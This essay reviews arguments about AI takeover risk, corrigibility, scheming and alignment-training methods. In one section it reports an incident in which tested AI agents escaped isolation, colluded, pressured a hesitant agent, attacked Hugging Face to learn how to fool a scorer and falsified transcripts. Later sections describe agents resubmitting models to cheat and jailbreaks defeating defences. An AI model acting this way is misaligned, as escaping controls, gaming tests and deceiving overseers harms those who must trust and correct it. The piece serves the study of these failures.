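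That period matters because people could still correct the AI's goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete goal can lead to steady improvement if a person keeps revising it and the AI doesn't waste resources. In the two-goods example, someone who started with 20 of *a* and 80 of *b* could have an AI increase *a* and then stop it at 50. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to revise its goal, and a takeover would remove both safeguards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes.

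The third step also assumes that the AI would try to satisfy its preferences as fully as possible. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will act as if they were maximizing one consistent measure of value, because otherwise they could be exploited. For instance, a trader could charge an agent with circular preferences a small fee for each swap until it was back where it started. Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about real systems. An agent that refuses to lie today, even if this means it will tell five lies tomorrow, is not maximizing honesty over time, but its preferences at any moment can still be consistent. The losses from inconsistency may also be small. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma than from making themselves immune to this kind of exploitation.

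### Would perfect values prevent a takeover?

Carlsmith points out that the argument for expecting a takeover applies just as well to an AI whose long-term values are perfect. Such an AI would want power so that it could do more good. It would leave people in charge only if they were about as likely as it was to bring about the best outcome, but people make mistakes and fight one another. So alien values are neither necessary nor sufficient to give an AI a reason to take over. The assistant that only wants full stops in the present conversation, for example, has alien values but no such reason.

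Alien values affect what happens after a takeover. An AI with perfect values would presumably use its power to help people flourish, while a paperclip maximizer would use people as raw material. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to focus on terminal values if "the main danger" means the worst outcome, but long-term ambition is the more basic cause if it means the loss of human control.

Alien values can also make a risky takeover more attractive. An AI that shares people's aims gets much of what it wants from a world that people run, while a paperclip maximizer gets almost nothing. Suppose the value of not taking over, *N*, is 10.5 for the first AI and 2 for the second, and the other numbers are as before. The first would need a 96 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover, but the second would need only 25 per cent. If success were certain, both would attempt it. Alien values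 therefore most affect whether an AI attempts a takeover while its chances are still uncertain, the period Carlsmith cares about most.

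## The case that the main danger is how motives extend to high-stakes situations

As long as a takeover would be risky for an AI, people largely decide what options it has. The AI has to do what people ask and turn down any chance to seize power, but its values don't have to be good enough to run the world. Carlsmith builds his alternative to the book's argument on this point. He calls an AI's behaviour rogue if it seeks power or evades correction against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by resisting shutdown. A dangerous input is a situation in which rogue behaviour could really succeed. On his view, safety depends on whether the AI rejects rogue options on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, whatever it would do on others.

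Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that developers might try to build. A "sovereign" AI has such good values that people could safely let it shape the whole future even if they couldn't stop it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but still follows instructions and doesn't go rogue. Carlsmith accepts that current techniques aren't fit for building a sovereign. As he understands Yudkowsky and Soares, they agree with him that corrigible AI is the better goal for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too.

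### Four steps from safe inputs to dangerous ones

Nobody can test directly whether an AI would reject a real chance to take over the world, because the test would give it that chance. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Such generalization isn't always hard. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the opportunity, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. Carlsmith divides the task for AI into four steps.

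1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it couldn't successfully go rogue, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't scheming, which means behaving well under observation in order to gain the chance to pursue other goals later.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new kinds of safe input, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs too.
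4. Give it instructions that forbid rogue behaviour on those inputs.

He expects writing the instructions to be fairly easy, since sabotage or a takeover would flagrantly violate almost any sensible ones. Checking behaviour accurately gets harder as AIs do work that people can't judge, and developers may then reward bad behaviour without knowing it. Preventing scheming seems to him the hardest of the four. Alien motives matter mainly because they affect whether the AI schemes and how its good behaviour carries over to high-stakes situations.

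Carlsmith illustrates the study of generalization with an AI trained never to press a button that would give it more computing power. Like other kinds of power, this would help with almost any task. The developers have never tested the AI on fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and want to know whether it will press the button when it first talks to one. They can learn a good deal by also leaving fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then checking whether the AI presses the button with them. If it doesn't, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans.

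However, Dolphins fans are much like Jets fans, whereas a real opportunity to seize power may be unlike every earlier safe situation. Carlsmith acknowledges this and suspects that some element of "stepping into the unknown" will always remain. Developers will also have to take this step more than once, because each new set of dangerous inputs requires another first attempt. On later attempts, they would at least have an earlier success as evidence and a capable AI they can trust to help.

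### The two gaps

Suppose an AI follows instructions on safe inputs because of a mix of strange drives. It will cause a catastrophe only if those drives also make it behave badly on the dangerous inputs it receives, not just on some input, and if it behaves badly by seeking power. Carlsmith thinks the book does too little to show that either condition holds. In his view, it mostly shows that the AI won't generalize perfectly, as if that were enough.

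Suppose the company gives bank account access to the assistant that lies after a double space. Its instructions about the account may never contain a double space. If they do, the assistant will lie about the balance, but it won't be trying to steal the money.

These gaps are wider for some kinds of alien-ness than for others. A reaction to spaces has no purpose, so only by coincidence would it produce the long series of well-chosen actions needed to gain power. But an AI with a strange long-term goal would have a reason to seek power, because power would help it achieve almost any such goal. Whether it goes rogue then depends on how strongly its other motives and the limits on its options hold it back.

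### Recognizing a cat and drawing the most cat-like picture

Carlsmith compares an AI choosing a picture that contains a cat with an AI choosing an option that fits a common-sense reading of its instructions. Image classifiers recognize cats well enough for practical use, even in unfamiliar pictures and despite the existence of adversarial images. He therefore expects that an AI could learn to recognize which options fit its instructions about as well as classifiers recognize cats, provided its training examples are accurate and it isn't scheming.

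A classifier whose idea of a cat is slightly off can still recognize nearly every cat, but the picture it scores highest might not look like a cat. Carlsmith's intuition is that recognizing cats tolerates more error than drawing the most cat-like picture possible, because recognition doesn't push the concept to its limit. It isn't obvious how to check this. When he asked in words for a maximally cat-like image, the results were quite reasonable. But he leans towards a different test, in which a computer searches for the picture that a network is most confident shows a cat. Asking in words may not produce that picture, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. A similar search produces adversarial images.

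He thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like recognizing cats. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing they could say. Even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible would probably behave oddly rather than dangerously, because it doesn't need control of the future to make its next remark schmonest.

Carlsmith therefore asks whether corrigibility is as fragile as value. An AI's way of making decisions might keep it corrigible when it meets unfamiliar options in the real world. Corrigibility is fragile if a slight change to that way of deciding would probably make the AI seek power in a catastrophic way, even though it still behaved identically in every test. Carlsmith hasn't seen an argument for this comparable even to the underdeveloped ones for the fragility of value, and he says any such argument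 must be consistent with how well machine learning systems already generalize.

One possible argument is that a corrigible AI lets people change its values, so they could make it less corrigible by mistake, while an incorrigible AI resists being changed back. Over a long enough time, errors would accumulate in one direction. When someone put this to Carlsmith, he answered that people could use corrigible AIs to counteract this drift. A reader of his essay mentions Paul Christiano's idea that an AI which roughly wants to keep people in control might want to correct its own remaining errors, which would also favour stability. Developers would still need to know how large an error has to be before an AI stops accepting correction, and they can't learn that from either argument.

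### When the AI chooses among plans

The comparison with image classifiers leaves out how the AI makes its final choice. It hardly matters which cat picture a program picks, but an AI with a difficult task will look for the plan most likely to succeed among the many it has thought of itself.

Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, and 1,000 of them involve something forbidden. It has a filter that lets through every permitted plan and, by mistake, each forbidden plan with a chance of one in 500. On average, two forbidden plans get through. If the AI then picked a plan at random, the chance of a forbidden one would be about 1 in 4,500. But suppose the forbidden plans all work better than the permitted ones, and the AI picks the plan that works best. It will choose a forbidden plan whenever at least one gets through. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of this is

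1 − (499/500)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 86 per cent.

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the search. An alien concept or sensitivity that almost never causes trouble on ordinary inputs could therefore cause constant trouble in an AI that plans. Carlsmith has accepted that generalization becomes more worrying under intense search. His analogy applies fairly well to routine work, where permitted plans succeed and the AI has little to gain from forbidden ones, but poorly to tasks where the AI could gain by breaking the rules.

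Even a constraint that works as intended doesn't rule out every harmful plan. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for corrigibility. Strengthening the constraint doesn't easily fix it. An AI that gives honesty too little weight will lie when enough is at stake, but one that gives it absolute weight may become so obsessed with removing the slightest chance that it is lying that it is of little use. It might also build another AI that lies.

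He answers in part that it matters why the AI pursues a result. If an AI tries to make money only because it was instructed to, and its grasp of those instructions breaks down in a strange situation, it may also stop pursuing money. That would make it less useful but not more dangerous. A reader objects that AIs trained by default methods will mainly aim at results, with rules as an outer shell. Such an AI would see an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing its task.

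### What past behaviour can't reveal

If an AI reasons from a goal, its past behaviour can be misleading even if its concepts aren't flawed. The AI that wants only reward, for example, has the same goal before and after it escapes its controls. Developers would predict the escape if they knew the goal, but not if they assumed that the AI's good behaviour would continue. They might discover the goal with safe tests in which the AI can get more reward by disobeying, as long as it doesn't realize it is being tested.

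Yudkowsky and Soares stress that new abilities also make the record less informative, because they bring options unlike those in training. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no rogue options, test the improved version thoroughly, and only then give it wider access. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI couldn't tell which cases developers would check, the dangerous inputs need not look different from those it trains on. But safe tests become scarcer as AIs improve. Carlsmith notes that an AI good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to at length.

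A change in an AI's design could undermine the evidence without anyone noticing. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 essay, describes researchers who correctly conclude that one type of AI is safe because it can't plot in secret. They later remove a limitation that was holding the AI back, not realizing that their conclusion depended on it, and go on treating the new system as safe. This could easily happen. But the essay's claim that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without their becoming agents is hard to defend now that language models have pursued goals of their own devising for days. A commenter made the more durable objection that AIs might do very useful research while doing all their serious planning in text that people can read.

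Scheming is worse because the AI interferes with the evidence. A competent schemer behaves in tests just as a corrigible AI would. Developers can stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but a clever AI may recognize it and wait for a real one. If developers train an AI until their detector finds no scheming, they may only teach it to hide its scheming better. Carlsmith considers this less likely if they keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result. A strange long-term goal is one possible reason to scheme, though Carlsmith saw little direct evidence of this in late 2025.

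### How reliable the AI has to be

The more dangerous inputs an AI meets, the more reliable it must be. If it goes rogue on each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1 per cent over a thousand dangerous inputs and 63 per cent over a million. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent over a million inputs would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million. When the chance is small, it is roughly the number of dangerous inputs times the failure rate, so halving either one roughly halves the chance.

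Testing alone can hardly establish such reliability. An AI would have to pass about three million independent tests without a failure before developers could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million. The tests would also have to be safe while still resembling the dangerous inputs. An image model that mislabels one photograph in a hundred is good enough for many purposes, but Carlsmith agrees that AIs that might destroy the world must meet a radically higher standard.

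Failures may not be independent, because copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of having a defect that makes it go rogue on every dangerous input, and that without the defect it never goes rogue. The average failure rate is the same as before, but the chance of at least one failure in a million inputs falls from 63 per cent to one in a million. If the defect exists, though, every copy goes rogue. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of an AI go rogue, people can use the rest to deal with them, but this would fail if the copies shared such a defect.

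Dangerous inputs also don't arrive at random, because some users look for ones that make a model misbehave, and a planning AI may steer itself into situations where its constraints fail. One AI's failure can cause other AIs to fail if they communicate. However, the 63 per cent is the chance of at least one rogue act, and most rogue acts would not end in catastrophe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

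In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day.

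In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed.

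The agents' aim is partly in dispute. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the test's answers, without malicious intent. OpenAI still calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to work out the secret code without solving the task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had got the code in the intended way, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI describes the same belief and says that the effort did not improve their scores. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

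This goal is not obviously alien, though the motive might be if the agents wanted a passing score for its own sake. Beyond the test, neither account reports the agents wanting anything that people would find strange. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather information or access that would help the group, as people on a team do.

Alien concepts don't explain the attack either. Agents joined it even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. One reasoned that the action was arguably unauthorized and might be risky, but that it served the goal. It correctly identified what was forbidden and went ahead anyway. A more human-like concept of authorization would have made no difference, because these agents lacked enough motivation to act on the concept they had.

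This weakens the comparison with cat pictures, because recognizing the forbidden option was not the difficult part. It also gives some support to the view that rules form only an outer shell around the drive to complete a task, because the agents kept pursuing a passing score with great skill after disregarding the limits on how to get it.

However, the incident isn't a clean test of Carlsmith's approach, because he assumes that developers have first trained and checked the AI accurately on safe inputs. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced attempts to probe the test environment, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. The models also had fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

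There is no clear sign of an alien sensitivity. One agent paused because it thought it should not do unauthorized harm, and another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. People also give way to pressure from colleagues. At least one agent refused to take part. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the LessWrong forum, quotes that agent as judging the plan malicious.

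The argument is strongest for unpredictable extrapolation. OpenAI trains some models to work together using approved tools, and believes the unauthorized messages began as a generalization from that training. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, describes the incident as a major warning shot. A commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and deception useful. The two views are compatible, because people can fail to foresee what a simple motive will lead to. But some of the surprise was avoidable. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

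Carlsmith's steps require developers to know which inputs are dangerous. OpenAI had treated the test as a safe input, but it stopped being safe when the agents found a way out. The agents' failures were also far from independent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and more than half of those that joined the message board took part in the attack. Many had the same reason to cheat, because their tasks were impossible, and they passed discoveries and goals to one another.

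Some agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents did this to deceive the scorer rather than to win a chance to pursue a hidden long-term goal, which shows that an AI can corrupt the evidence about its behaviour for ordinary reasons. The conclusions about motives are preliminary, because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to read more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

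### How each kind could contribute to a catastrophe

An alien terminal value could give an AI a reason to seize power and determine what the AI did with it. Such a value matters most if it concerns the distant future and the AI has so many ways to take over that none of its other motives would stop it. It would also be especially dangerous in a less powerful AI that could scheme, because that AI could wait until it had better options.

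Alien concepts could leave gaps in the rules that keep an AI safe. These gaps matter most when an AI searches hard for effective plans and a rule such as honesty is the main thing holding it back. An assistant that follows schmonesty instead of honesty could then commit a large fraud that its own rule allowed. This danger would be much smaller if the AI had little reason to look for such plans, or if several different rules forbade them.

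An alien sensitivity could cause an AI to lose its restraint in response to a trivial input, such as a double space. One misbehaving copy would probably be a nuisance, but the same trigger could reach millions of copies at once, or an attacker could discover and use it. For this to be catastrophic, the trigger would have to leave the AI's skills intact, because a model that only produced gibberish would be bad at carrying out a harmful plan.

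Unpredictable extrapolation could lead developers to give an AI dangerous options because they wrongly believed that it would reject them. This problem matters most for AIs of intermediate ability that aren't scheming, while people still use tests to decide how much access to give them. It can arise even if the AI has no strange values or concepts. The assistant that might lie to prevent a disaster might also seize control of a power grid to prevent one, for reasons that its developers would understand.

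## Which kinds a better understanding of generalization could remove

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs built with current methods will be "alien by strong default". He distinguishes this from being "unavoidably alien", which would mean that no amount of research could help. He hopes that developers will learn to control how training generalizes, and so make AI motives much more human-like. How realistic this hope is depends on the kind of alienness and on what counts as removing it.

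### Predicting, revealing and changing

A better understanding of generalization could let developers predict, before training, how a model will behave on new inputs. It could also help them find or change a strange motive that a model already has.

Being able to predict how an AI will behave in new situations is enough to remove unpredictable extrapolation. If the company could work out in advance that its assistant would lie to prevent a disaster, the assistant would no longer be alien in this sense, even if the company disliked what it predicted.

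An alien sensitivity is harder to remove. The company could strip extra spaces from every question, but the assistant would still lie if a double space got through, so removing the sensitivity means changing the assistant. The same is true of an alien terminal value, because an assistant that wants full stops will still want them after its developers find out.

People can make some alien concepts familiar by learning them, without changing the AI. If the company's staff learned to apply schmonesty, it would stop being alien but would still permit the same deceptions, so making a concept familiar doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous.

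Developers usually need all three abilities. They have to find a motive before they can try to change it, and they have to predict what else the change will do. Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after each change to an AI's training to see a summary of its behaviour on every input that is safe to test. He thinks researchers are in a much better position to study AI behaviour than human behaviour, because they can run huge numbers of controlled experiments on AIs quickly and cheaply.

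### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can change what a model learns from bad training examples by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when they use the model. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe this method (Tan, Woodruff et al.; Wichers, Ebtekar et al.).

Tan and colleagues first tried it on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered ordinary chat requests in English but still often used all capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in all capitals.

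They suggest that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose a model can respond only in Spanish or English, and responds in Spanish with probability *p*. Each Spanish example then pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

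In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly instructing it to speak Spanish, which supports their explanation. The effect was weaker in the corresponding experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

The method also works against emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model malicious in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the effect for three sets of training data, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One set contained nothing harmful, only unpopular tastes such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The test questions covered quite different subjects from the training examples, but they were chat questions rather than long tasks with real consequences.

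Wichers and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, on tasks closer to their training. They trained one model entirely on programs that cheated by working only for the test case shown. With two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. They also trained a model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating, then reversed that pattern in the test. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

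The wording of the instruction matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from flattering users about their maths. In both papers, instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour did little or nothing. Developers therefore need some idea of what they want to prevent, and would struggle to write an instruction against a value nobody had thought of.

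### When a cure leaves a trigger

A model that passes the usual tests after such treatment can still misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment by adding cues from the training data to the test questions.

The first remedy was to dilute the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture containing 20 per cent insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they were instructed to write their answers as Python strings, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

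The second remedy was to train the model on good conduct after the insecure code, but even 10,000 examples did not remove the misbehaviour that coding cues brought out. The third was inoculation prompting, but the added instruction became a trigger for misbehaviour, as did harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own answers or including written reasoning generally reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

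These remedies can thus replace a general tendency to misbehave with an alien sensitivity to certain cues, which ordinary tests are less likely to catch. A developer who tested a model only with the standard questions would think the problem had gone. The remedies may still be worth using, since they also reduced misbehaviour when the cues were present.

### Looking inside the model

Some methods act on a model's internal activity instead. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared this activity when a model showed a trait and when it did not, and used the average difference as a direction for the trait. They did this for malice, flattery and making up facts.

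These directions help with all three tasks. Researchers can predict which traits training will strengthen by measuring how much further the training answers lie along each direction than the model's own answers do. After training, the model's shift along a direction correlated strongly with how much of the trait it showed (0.76 to 0.97). To prevent the shift, the researchers pushed the model towards the unwanted trait during training and stopped afterwards. As with inoculation prompting, training then put less pressure on the model to develop the trait itself.

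These experiments used two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, and new questions chosen to bring out the traits. The method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary words, so it is poorly suited to finding traits that people have never described.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require anyone to name the trait beforehand. Researchers look for prominent directions in the model's activity, inspect the texts that activate them and pick out those that seem irrelevant or undesirable. During training, they remove each chosen direction from the activity. If *h* is the activity and *v* is a direction of length one, they replace *h* with

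*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The model must then learn the task without using that direction. This restriction reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task, and it needed no examples of the general misbehaviour. Like Tan and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues tested their models on general questions far from the training subject. They also tried tasks in which a misleading pattern held throughout the training data but failed in the test.

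Someone still has to recognize which directions are undesirable, and a researcher who mistook schmonesty for honesty would leave it in.

### Changing what a model reads first

Developers can also intervene in pre-training. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked passages of training text as desirable or undesirable, so that a model could learn from both but write like the desirable ones. This reduced undesirable output, such as abusive language, by up to a factor of ten. It also reduced such output when the researchers chose prompts to provoke it. The models were tiny by present standards.

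In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AIs that behave well or badly. Adding text about well-behaved AIs reduced measured misalignment from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding text about misaligned AIs increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

This could make a model less likely to act like the scheming AIs in fiction. It would help less with a drive that arises later, during reinforcement learning, and has no counterpart in the model's pretraining data.

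### Letting AI search for the cure

Finding a good training method takes many experiments, and AI can now run some of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score.

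Each fault had three to five tests. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero overall. The agents therefore could not neglect any test.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in conversations of up to five turns, in which another AI tried to bring out the fault. They also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not generalize. Varied tests therefore seem to matter, and a fault that only one test measures may be hard to remove this way.

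The agents beat 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

They also had one AI correct a slightly more capable one. Training on about 2,400 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. However, Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the early version had already had some training in good conduct.

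All ten faults have names and tests. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have no target if a fault were new or very rare, and they did not check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### A decade of adversarial training

Developers have tried longest to remove the sensitivities of image classifiers. In adversarial training, a computer searches for the small alteration to each picture that misleads the network most, and the network then learns to label the altered picture correctly. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed this as

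min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>|δ| ≤ ε</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, δ is the alteration, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. *L* measures the network's error, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average error when each picture has the worst allowed alteration.

Their network correctly labelled about 46 per cent of altered pictures from the ten-category photographs mentioned earlier, with changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent in 2024, and another group has since reached about 75. Chang Liu and colleagues reported about 60 per cent in 2023 on a harder collection with a thousand categories, with changes half as large.

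In exchange, the networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bartoldson's network labels about 94 per cent of these correctly, while the best ordinary networks exceed 99 per cent. On the thousand-category collection, Liu's network labels about 79 per cent correctly, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best ordinary networks.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues explained in 2018 why there might have to be a cost. In their model, one plain feature of each input indicates the right label with probability *p*, and many faint patterns each help a little. An attacker can reverse the faint patterns but not the plain feature. If a classifier gets a share *q* of unaltered inputs wrong, its accuracy on altered inputs can be at most

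*q* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.9, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on unaltered inputs can be right at most 9 per cent of the time on altered ones. A classifier that uses only the plain feature is right 90 per cent of the time on both.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the alterations that fool adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people, often resembling the category the network wrongly chooses, so the remaining errors are less alien. But a network may still be sensitive to kinds of change that were not included in its training. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found that networks trained against several kinds of change at once did worse on each kind than networks trained against that kind alone.

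For language models, there is no agreed limit on how far an attacker may change a request. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke through most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the success rates originally reported for attacks on most of them were near zero. Carlsmith treats jailbreaks as a warning that getting good behaviour can be hard even when developers can recognize it and test for it safely.

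### Giving networks human categories

To make an AI's concepts more human, researchers can train it on human judgements of similarity. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in Nature in 2025. They started from an existing dataset of people's judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Shown a dog, a trout and a lorry, most people would choose the lorry, but a network might choose the trout because its picture has a blue background.

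They first trained a teacher network to imitate these choices. They then used the teacher to judge many more pictures than people had, and trained other vision networks on its judgements. These networks' similarity judgements matched people's more closely, both for broad groups such as animals and for finer distinctions. The cases that were hard for the networks also matched more closely the cases that are hard for people. On several tasks, the networks performed better on pictures unlike those in their training.

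This is the best evidence that training can make a network's concepts more like human ones, and it suggests that this can be done without reducing performance. But concepts that only nearly match human ones could remain after such training. Honesty and schmonesty agree on nearly every case that a collection of judgements would contain, and no existing collection includes misleading sentences separated by a remark about colour. The study also concerns how networks group pictures, so it doesn't show that a model would use human concepts in deciding what to do.

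A system much more capable than people would probably also need concepts they lack. AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters partly because it uses ideas they had not learned, and it would presumably play worse without those ideas. Carlsmith raises a similar worry that AIs that must do their main thinking in terms people can read might be slower or more expensive to develop, and that full superintelligence might be impossible under that restriction.

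However, an AI might not need human concepts for everything. A system that designs medicines could use chemical categories that nobody understands while still using the ordinary concept of lying to decide what to tell its users. Developers would then have to protect only the concepts that limit its behaviour. This would work less well if the AI had to judge plans that people couldn't follow. It would need to translate each plan into terms that human rules cover, which is the same problem as with the diamond vault.

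### Why a test must stay out of training

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. Carlsmith thinks it could help developers work towards more human-like motives if they keep some of it for validation, which means checking a trained model without training on the results.

Suppose the company's testers find fifty questions with double spaces that make the assistant lie, and the company trains it to answer them truthfully. The assistant may have lost the habit of lying when it sees double spaces, or it may have learned only to answer those fifty questions truthfully. The company can find out only by testing the assistant on other questions with double spaces that were kept out of the training.

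A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one in ten of the versions that the company trains is sound, and its test misses the flaw in 5 per cent of the others. If it trains fresh versions until one passes, the chance that this version is sound is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69 per cent.

Now suppose the company trains every version on the test, and that this teaches the flawed versions the right answers without fixing them. Every version then passes, so a passing version has only a 10 per cent chance of being sound. In practice the training might fix some versions, but the company could no longer use the test to tell which.

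Developers can also make a test less reliable, though more slowly, by repeatedly adjusting their methods until models pass it, since they may end up favouring methods that leave flaws the test can't detect.

Chen and colleagues took precautions against both problems. The agents never saw the questions in any test, and the researchers used the unseen test to choose which leading method to study further. Because that test had influenced the choice, they used the conversations with an AI auditor as the final check. They still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

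Validation would not catch scheming even if developers kept every question secret. All the flawed versions in the example would behave well and pass, so the chance would again be 10 per cent. Carlsmith suggests that adding random noise to a model's internal activity might reveal a tendency the model is trying to hide. Researchers could also separately study the ingredients of scheming, such as a model's awareness that it is in training, in models that do not have all of them.

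### From weaker models to stronger ones

Most of these methods have succeeded on small models, or on traits that the researchers themselves introduced. A sceptic can argue that these successes are weak evidence about the systems that would be most dangerous. The main study of automated researchers tested increases in model size of at most 4.7-fold, and the Claude experiment involved only a slight increase in ability. Stronger models may have faults that weaker ones lack, and some of these may appear only in tasks that last for days. Chen and colleagues worry that research on such faults would be slower than research on capabilities, because each experiment would take so long.

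Carlsmith also expects increases in ability to change an AI's psychology more deeply and less predictably than new options would. He compares giving a person who seems very nice a chance to kill you and steal your money with giving them the same chance after a drug that makes them more intelligent. He would prefer developers to take the first kind of risk.

He answers part of the sceptical case by pointing out that no single method has to work all the way from present models to superintelligence, because each generation of AI only has to help make the next one safe. But the risk of failure accumulates. If each of ten steps independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. Success at one step could improve the chances at the next, but an unnoticed flaw could pass between generations.

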